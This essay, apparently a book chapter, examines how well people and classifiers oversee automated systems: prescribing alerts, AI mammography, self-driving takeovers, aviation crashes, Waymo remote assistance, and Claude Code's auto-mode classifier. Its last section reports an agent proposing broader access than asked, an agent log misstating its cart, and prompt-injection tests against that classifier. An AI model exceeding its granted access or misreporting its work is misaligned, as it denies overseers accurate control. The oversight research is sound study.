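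The trial divided nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two hospitals into two groups. When someone in the control group tried to order the second drug of the pair, a pharmacist phoned to warn them, as was already standard. In the other group, the computer blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*). Clinicians could get past this block, which Strom's team called a nearly hard stop, by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They gave that reason only seven times.

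The researchers counted a success if the clinician did not reorder the blocked drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the group with the block, and in 13.5% of the 148 equivalent cases in the control group. The block worked best in the first three months and then gradually lost some of its effect, so people may get used even to an alert they can't dismiss with a click.

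The university's ethics board stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. None of the four patients suffered identifiable harm. The board had at first objected to the trial because it was so sure the block would work that it thought denying it to the control group might be unethical.

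It's unclear whether stopping the trial was right. Compared with the control group's rate, the block prevented about 85 extra repeat orders, or 21 for each delay. But the 194 alerts involved only 52 patients, so about one in 13 of those patients had necessary treatment delayed. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that it's unclear whether the delays or the drug combination did more harm, because nobody had checked the records of the patients who received both drugs to see how many bled.

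In terms of the break-even condition, the block raised both the catch rate and the false-stop rate. A false stop costs a trading firm some business, but a patient with a blood clot or a dangerous infection can't safely wait for treatment. After the trial, the hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

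### Ranking alerts by severity

A hospital can also reserve its most disruptive alerts for the most serious risks. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two American hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions, but only one displayed alerts differently according to severity. Clinicians at that hospital accepted 100% of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other, according to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*.

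The most severe alerts at the first hospital were hard stops, which clinicians had to accept, so the 100% acceptance rate is weak evidence that ranking changes how people respond. Clinicians could override moderately severe alerts, and they accepted 29% of these with ranking and 10% without. This is better evidence, though the two hospitals may have differed in other ways.

Removing alerts for lower-risk drug interactions has stronger support. Bakker and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2024) ran a randomised trial with nearly 10,000 patients in nine Dutch intensive care units. Experts decided which interactions posed a high risk in intensive care, where staff already watch patients closely, and the hospitals switched off alerts for the rest. Patients then received 12% fewer high-risk combinations, apparently because doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts. The trial measured prescriptions,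 so it doesn't show how much harm this prevented.

### Wrong AI advice misled even experienced radiologists

Prescribing alerts follow fixed rules, and a doctor can usually see which rule an order broke. An AI system for medical imaging assesses the same images the doctor sees, often without providing a reason the doctor can check.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how radiologists respond when an AI system's suggestion is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

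| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did much better than the others but still gave the wrong grade more than half the time.

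The suggestions alone were right for 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. Combining the two columns in that proportion gives an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced readers and about 71% for the very experienced ones. The inexperienced readers would have scored better by copying every suggestion, while the very experienced readers did about one percentage point better than the suggestions alone.

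The result shows how readers can fail but not how often they do in practice, because a good screening system is wrong much less than 30% of the time and its errors may be easier or harder to spot than invented ones.

### A large trial found more cancers with AI

A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women tested an AI system in routine breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the full results. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in Sweden. In the other group, the AI first scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read those with the highest score, and one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

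In one trial, screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not increase false alarms. Interim results had shown that radiologists had 44% fewer readings, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial.

The denominator of those percentages includes interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Many of these are fast-growing, so preventing them is one of the main aims of screening. They were 12% less common with AI, though this could be due to chance. The trial was mainly designed to check whether having fewer readings would make interval cancers much more common, and it found that it did not.

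The rise in detection may therefore overstate the benefit. Screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, while interval cancers fell only from about 1.8 to 1.6 per 1,000. For each interval cancer that the AI group avoided, screening found about seven extra cancers. Some would have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, in which case the women would have been treated unnecessarily. Only longer follow-up can show how many there were of each kind.

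The trial found that AI support worked well even though wrong suggestions mislead even experts, partly because it measured the net effect of a system that was usually right. Dratsch and colleagues measured what happened when the AI was wrong. Radiologists in Sweden may have followed bad scores too, but the good scores helped more.

In the experiment the AI only offered an opinion, but in the trial it also decided how many people would read each mammogram. That moved work from the women least likely to have cancer to those most likely to, and left radiologists more time for each difficult case. It may also have reduced people's tendency to miss rare things, since a reader who knows that a batch is high-risk has more reason to keep looking. In the low-risk batch it makes that tendency worse, because the one reader will see even fewer cancers than before.

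The time available for review also matters. A radiologist can go back to a suspicious image, compare it with the woman's previous one or ask a colleague, and a few extra minutes do the patient no harm.

The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show how many cancers the radiologists caught that the AI would have missed. It also doesn't settle whether radiologists who always have AI support will stay as good at reading images without it. The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that they will.

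### Warnings that a patient is getting worse

Hospitals also use software to warn staff that a patient may soon deteriorate, often from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested an early and widely used sepsis model, made by the software company Epic, on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while generating alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have lost little by learning to ignore it.

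Later systems have done better in randomised trials. In *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (2025), Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested one called CONCERN for a year, covering nearly 61,000 hospital stays in 74 units of two American health systems. Half the units received its risk scores. Patients in those units had a 36% lower risk of dying at any given time in hospital, and their stays were about 11% shorter. They were also 25% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care, perhaps because staff noticed trouble earlier and moved them while intensive care could still help.

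CONCERN gets much of its information from nurses' record-keeping. Its model uses patterns such as extra checks on a patient at unusual hours, which suggest that a nurse is worried before the measurements look alarming. The software then shows that worry to the rest of the team. A nurse with Levitt's doubts might not convey them in a conversation with a busy colleague, but the record would still show any extra checks.

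*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2024) tested a sepsis alert that used a simple rule instead of AI. The rule was based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. The trial covered about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. Patients were about 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days when nurses received the alerts.

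Responding to a deterioration warning is less demanding than responding to a prescribing alert. A doctor who sees a drug warning has to decide, usually from information already on the screen, whether to give up an order they believed was right. A nurse who sees a deterioration warning can gather new evidence by examining the patient. If the alarm is false, the visit takes a few minutes and no treatment is stopped.

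## Can a person take over from, or overrule, a machine already in motion?

Someone who takes over a car or an aircraft has to work out what is wrong while it keeps moving, whereas a nurse who gets a warning about a patient can go to the bedside and look. Designers have sometimes assumed that a person in a moving vehicle could identify the problem in a few seconds, but in several fatal accidents the people involved needed longer or had conflicting instructions.

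### Drivers grab the wheel before they understand the road

In a typical takeover experiment, people sit in a simulator while the car drives itself. The car then sounds an alarm, for example because a broken-down vehicle is blocking the lane, and researchers time how long the driver takes to brake, steer or switch off the automation. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages in individual tests ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20.

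Drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a phone or another device, if they were doing something that kept their eyes off the road, or if the car displayed its request without a sound or vibration. Age made no consistent difference. Drivers were faster when the danger was urgent and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. That practice probably makes the average times too short, since a driver on a real road may not have taken over in an emergency for months.

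Averages also hide the slow drivers, who are the most likely to crash. The meta-analysis found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer. Suppose drivers average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. Even if their times followed a bell curve, about one in 44 would need more than 6 seconds, and real reaction times usually have a longer tail. Martens and Zhang (2020) add in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the analysis covered how quickly people took over, not how well they drove afterwards.

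People given less warning can take over faster but perform worse. In a study by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers given five seconds' warning of an obstacle decided faster than those given seven, but generally drove worse.

Understanding a scene takes longer than touching the controls. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic clips of 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road. Their placements improved until the clips lasted about 7 to 12 seconds. At 65 mph, a car travels about 670 feet in seven seconds. Their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who responds in the average 2.7 seconds may therefore be steering without knowing what is in the next lane.

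### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

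| Time before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Approaches at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | Changes the classification several times, including to "unknown object" and "bicyclist" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Determines that a collision is imminent but does not brake | Still looking down |
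| About 1 second | Continues without braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and begins to slow | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |
| Impact | Travelling at 39 mph | Has not yet braked |

The software had more than four seconds in which it could have braked gently, but it didn't, because it never correctly predicted the pedestrian's path. Each time it reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

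Uber had also restricted emergency braking. When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second, because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. If braking could no longer prevent the collision by then, the system would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. It relied on the driver, but the alert came too late for her to do anything.

Uber's modified Volvo came with emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during automated driving. When Volvo simulated the crash with that system on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

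The NTSB nevertheless named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down for long periods throughout the trip. Its investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports them. At 43 mph, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes hard needs about 180 feet to stop, so she would have had to notice the pedestrian about three seconds before impact, but she looked up only one second before.

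Uber had made such a lapse more likely. It had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which gave the remaining driver more to do and left nobody else in the car to notice if she stopped watching. A camera recorded the driver, but Uber rarely checked the footage. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and criticised Uber for having no effective countermeasures.

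### The moral crumple zone

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for the death. In 2020, a grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone." In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the person nearest to an automated system with the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame despite having had only limited control over what the system did, which protects the technology and its makers.

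The driver in Tempe only partly fits that description. She had a working brake pedal, watching the road was her job, and she would probably have had time to brake if she had been watching. But Uber had chosen to disable one braking system, restrict another and remove the second person from the car, and only the driver received a criminal penalty. A Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand for not aborting missiles within seconds fits the description better.

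A company that expects the reviewer to take the blame also has less reason to fix the system by paying for a second sensor or a second person. Prosecuting reviewers may make others more careful, but even careful people lose attention on a long watch.

### Boeing expected pilots to react within seconds

Pilots are far better trained than most drivers, but the designers of the Boeing 737 MAX still expected too much of them. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s at steep angles, and it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor.

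In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds, in line with federal guidance. On that assumption, Boeing did not classify the failure as catastrophic, a rating that would have required more protection than one sensor could provide. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic.

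Boeing's tests also left out most of what would confuse a crew. According to a 2019 NTSB report on the assumptions behind the analysis, the tests moved the tail as MCAS would but did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause the movement. In a real failure, the bad sensor would set off other warnings at the same time. The accident crews had to interpret several symptoms, some of them contradictory, instead of the single one that pilots faced in the tests.

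As Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the captain's control column started to shake, which normally warns of a stall. The two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. MCAS, an automatic system that Boeing had not mentioned in the pilots' manual, then began pushing the nose down. Each time the captain corrected this with the switches on his control column, MCAS pushed again five seconds later. He countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

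Another crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and after several unwanted movements they cut power to the motor that moved the tail and flew on to Jakarta. Their flight is evidence that people could recover, but also that recovery depended heavily on working out the cause, because neither crew had a warning that identified the cause.

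Boeing had told airlines which procedure to use before Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019. The crew cut power to the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the wheel that moves the tail manually against the force of the air. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

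Reaction times measured in tests are therefore a poor estimate of how long a crew needs in an emergency. The Qantas 72 captain pulled back at once because he didn't need to diagnose the dive first, but the 737 crews had to work out which of many warnings mattered and then choose the right switch. Boeing later revised MCAS to require less of pilots. It now compares two sensors, activates only once per event, and can't push harder than a pilot can pull.

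### Two sound instructions over Überlingen

The pilots in the next case had working instruments and two sources of good advice. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo jet were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The airliner carried 69 people, most of them children, and the cargo jet carried two pilots. Both aircraft had TCAS, a device that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is likely. The devices coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

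A Swiss air traffic controller was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested. Technicians had taken part of his collision-warning system out of service, and his main telephone line was down, so controllers in Germany who saw the danger could not reach him. He noticed the danger 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend.

Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, and the cargo jet's crew received one to descend. The Tupolev's first officer pointed out the instruction to climb, but another pilot answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who had no display of TCAS instructions, repeated his order. The cargo crew followed their TCAS instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing everyone on board.

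Either instruction would probably have prevented the collision if it had been the only one. With only TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the cargo jet descended, and with only the controller, the Tupolev would have descended while the cargo jet stayed level. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the cargo jet's crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended.

The German investigators found that the rules on whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller were incomplete and partly contradictory. The cargo crew had been trained to put TCAS first, but the Tupolev's operating manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding a collision. The problem was already known. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners had narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's order to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to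 climb. Japan had asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, to look into it.

In 2003, ICAO made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's. A controller who hears that a crew is responding to a TCAS instruction must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

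TCAS is a sensible choice for the last half-minute because it updates faster than a controller's radar and coordinates both aircraft. But much of the benefit comes from everyone following the same rule. A rule that always put the controller first would also have made the crews safer, although it would have failed whenever the controller was late or mistaken.

Blame went higher up the organization in this case than in Tempe. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four managers at Skyguide, the controller's employer. A man who had lost his wife and children in the collision had killed the controller in 2004.

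### A remote worker told a Waymo to pass a school bus

Driverless taxis have nobody at the wheel to take over, but they can request help from a remote worker in uncertain situations. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says its remote staff don't monitor or drive the cars. They answer questions and sometimes suggest a path, usually within seconds, and the car's software determines whether to use the advice. Tesla lets remote staff drive its cars at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers, a truck from the driverless-truck company Aurora should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

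On 12 January 2026, a Waymo without passengers in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No". The car then drove past the bus, breaking Texas law but hitting nobody.

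The car acted correctly until a human worker gave it false information. It could have kept waiting safely, with only a short delay. Four other vehicles had passed the bus before the worker replied, which may have made the scene look less like a required stop, but investigators have not explained the mistake.

A slow connection is an unlikely explanation. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report critical of the industry from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, raises the possibility that the worker saw outdated information. But Waymo's letter to Markey gives a typical one-way delay of 0.15 seconds for its US centres, and the bus had its signals on long enough for four vehicles to pass. According to the same letter, Waymo rates its workers on both correctness and handling time, which gives them some reason to hurry even when the car can safely wait.

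Markey's office also doubts the companies' claim that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. In its letter, Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. That car could check the suggestion against its own sensor data. In Austin, the car requested help because its software was uncertain about the bus, so it had much less basis for rejecting the answer. Waymo could have the car treat the two answers differently, since a mistaken "no" puts children at risk while a mistaken "yes" causes only a short wait.

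Remote workers did not cause all of Waymo's school bus violations. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, Waymo attributed 12 citations from autumn 2025 to software. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo updated the software in November, but the violations continued. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator is now reviewing happened after the update. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026), Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026.

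Remote workers presumably prevent some errors too, but nobody outside the companies can say how many, because all seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo wrote in its letter that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before a worker answers, so in most cases the worker adds nothing. In one published case, a worker clearly helped after a crash. NTSB investigators report that when a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote worker called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

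### When every car asks at once

A remote worker can also be too busy to help. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a confirmation request. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for a response.

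The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that more than 1,500 Waymos stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Staff had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases.

Waymo told Markey two months later that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. If 1,500 cars had asked for help at once and each answer had taken 30 seconds (an invented figure), 70 workers would have needed almost 11 minutes, even if they had ignored every other city. A small team can handle requests in normal conditions because requests from different cars are mostly independent, but a power cut makes them all arrive together.

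The stalled cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff help each car separately. Stopping was safe for a single car on a quiet street, but not for the city when hundreds of cars stopped at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the incident an "operational management failure" and saw no sign that the cars' software had failed.

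Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections with fewer confirmations. That should shorten the queue, but it removes a human check that Waymo had added out of caution. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often those confirmations caught a mistake, which Waymo has not published.

### Remote drivers hit fences at low speed

Tesla gives its remote staff more power, and in at least three crashes a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, a robotaxi in Austin would not move forward, so the safety monitor in the car asked for help. The remote operator took control, turned left and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that neither car was carrying passengers.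 Electrek (2026) reports a third crash, in Houston, for which Tesla's federal filing listed a remote driver.

In the first two crashes, the operators took over cars that had signaled for help and then hit fixed objects. They had to judge distance and speed through cameras and a network connection, without feeling the car move. Three crashes can't show whether remote driving is usually worthwhile, because Tesla has not disclosed how many cars its staff have moved safely. The speed limit did make the mistakes less dangerous, since a car at 9 mph has about 5% of the energy it would have at 40 mph.

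## How well do people review the actions of AI agents?

Like Waymo's remote workers, users of coding agents answer questions from a machine, but they may have to answer hundreds a day. Anthropic's paid testers answered poorly, but people have done better when they had more time and no stake in getting the job finished.

### How an agent asks for permission

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes the user's request, proposes an action such as editing a file or running a command, receives the result and proposes the next action. When Claude Code runs with manual approval, it shows the user the text of a proposed command before running it. The user can approve the command, reject it, or approve all such commands from then on.

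In auto mode, a classifier judges each proposed action in the user's place. Anthropic designed it to block actions that are irreversible, destructive, or directed outside the user's environment. The classifier also compares each action with the request. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude proposed using a role with full administrative control, and the classifier caught the mismatch.

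After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to do the job or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the program goes back to manual approval. The classifier should never approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, so users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### What the testers caught

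Anthropic published its experiment with the 1,053 paid testers in August 2026. The testers worked in an environment built for the test. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the experiment was studying their answers to approval prompts. The dangerous command each tester saw existed only as text, so approving it did no damage.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

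| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the person and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%). That is six more than the classifier alone would have stopped and 800 more than the person alone.

People also did worse on the commands that the classifier missed, catching six of 116, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% overall. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if every tester saw a different command, but it is weaker evidence if many testers saw the same few. Either way, the commands that got past the classifier seem to have looked harmless to people too.

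A reviewer who catches so few additional harmful actions rarely saves enough money to cover the cost of their time. In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and each harmful action costs $10,000. Someone who reviewed every action in addition to this classifier would prevent about $570 of loss for $5,000 of labour, even if they never stopped a harmless action. The review would break even only if each harmful action cost about $88,000.

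The testers got worse as their sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Turan's simulated reviewer also declined, though it started out perfect. Some of the testers' decline may be a selection effect, because those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest and read least from the start.

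Testers who had seen few prompts missed 83% of the dangerous commands, which alert fatigue can't explain. They may not have expected any danger, and they had nothing of their own at risk. Some may not have understood what the commands would do.

### What users do in their own projects

Outside the experiment, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Like a doctor's override rate, this figure is little evidence by itself of how well they review. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous and there were no other reason to reject any, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

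Users are much more critical of plans. Claude can describe what it intends to do and ask the user to accept the plan, and users reject 39% of these plans. Users can compare a plan for the whole task with what they wanted, whereas judging a single command in the middle of the work can take technical knowledge of files they aren't looking at. Most of the rejected plans were presumably unsuitable rather than dangerous, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans users would catch. But the same people who approve nearly every command will push back on an agent when they can judge what it proposes.

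Many users have turned off at least some permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules allow any command, and many more allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the permission checks. Without a classifier, these users would realistically have no review.

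Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

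This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. People may prefer manual approval when they work on something fragile, which would make those sessions look worse no matter how well they reviewed. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the monitoring flagged. If 1,000 sessions in each mode had produced 100 flags with manual approval and 300 with auto mode, the reported percentages would mean about six seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and seven with auto mode. The grading model could also have made mistakes, but these would affect the comparison only if they differed between the two modes.

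### How fair was the comparison?

Anthropic sells Claude Code and had a commercial reason to want this result. Among its business customers, users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and an agent that doesn't stop to ask can work for hours. A vendor ran the sessions and recorded the answers, which gives some protection against bias, but Anthropic commissioned and published the study.

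The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. Programmers with their own database at risk might read a command more carefully than a paid tester would. But they might also be more absorbed in their work and more impatient with interruptions. The high approval rate and the widespread use of rules to avoid prompts suggest that real users aren't especially careful, but neither measures their catch rate.

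A more serious gap is that Anthropic did not publish the experiment's false-stop rates, and a catch rate of 89% is hard to interpret without them. The software company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included at least one block. This suggests that the classifier doesn't interrupt constantly, but it doesn't show how many of those blocks were right.

In the usage data, users reject only 3% of prompts, so they can't wrongly stop much more than 3% of harmless commands. In the earlier example, where a wrongful stop costs $50, the classifier would be the better choice as long as its false-stop rate was no more than about 15 percentage points higher than the users'. A classifier with a higher rate than that would be very annoying to use, so the missing number probably wouldn't reverse the comparison, but it could change the size of the advantage.

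The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve one action after another. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. He doubts that a classifier can recognise every such attack when the harmful step looks like routine work, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do damage.

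Anthropic commissioned an outside test of prompt injection from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% when Anthropic's latest models ran without permission checks, so the models themselves resisted almost all the attacks and left few for the classifier to block. The test had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether people would have done better or worse.

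In a tougher test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first. After Anthropic improved it, the miss rate fell to 7%, including on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. These attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would normally do unprompted, so the 7% figure doesn't estimate how often the classifier fails in ordinary use.

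Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on. This advice fits the break-even condition, because one bad change can cost far more than $88,000 and such changes are few enough to examine slowly. But it also depends on people checking those changes better than the testers checked theirs. That is plausible for an engineer who knows the system and would have to repair it, but the experiment included no such engineers.

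### Reviewing work that an agent has finished

People have more time when they check a completed task, but they still miss many errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, a description of each step and screenshots.

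In the first study, people ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six users noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer.

Another user ordered food through the agent and read in its log that it had put three items in the cart, but the cart contained only two. The log was the agent's own account, so the user still needed to check the cart. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

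The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People used each format on different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's procedure looked sensible, but an agent can follow a sensible procedure and still make a mistake, such as copying down the wrong price.

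For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the original. Half the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the original. The counts in the first two rows of the table can be calculated from the published averages for accuracy and confidence.

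| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers that people rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display made people faster but did not raise their catch rate. Accuracy rose slightly because people made two fewer false stops, which could easily be chance. People also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. That result is imprecise because there were so few participants, but it is a bad sign for a display meant to support checking. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that a column of green check marks may have reassured people even where the agent had ticked a requirement by mistake.

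The 54% catch rate is about four times that of Anthropic's testers, but these reviewers had several advantages. Checking was their only task, they spent nearly four minutes on each answer, and they could search the web or redo the task themselves. Half of the answers were wrong, so errors were common. Several participants said they would not make that much effort in everyday use. The agent in the third study ran on GPT-5, a model from 2025. Newer agents make fewer simple mistakes, so the errors left for reviewers are rarer and probably subtler.

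### Errors that begin long before the failure

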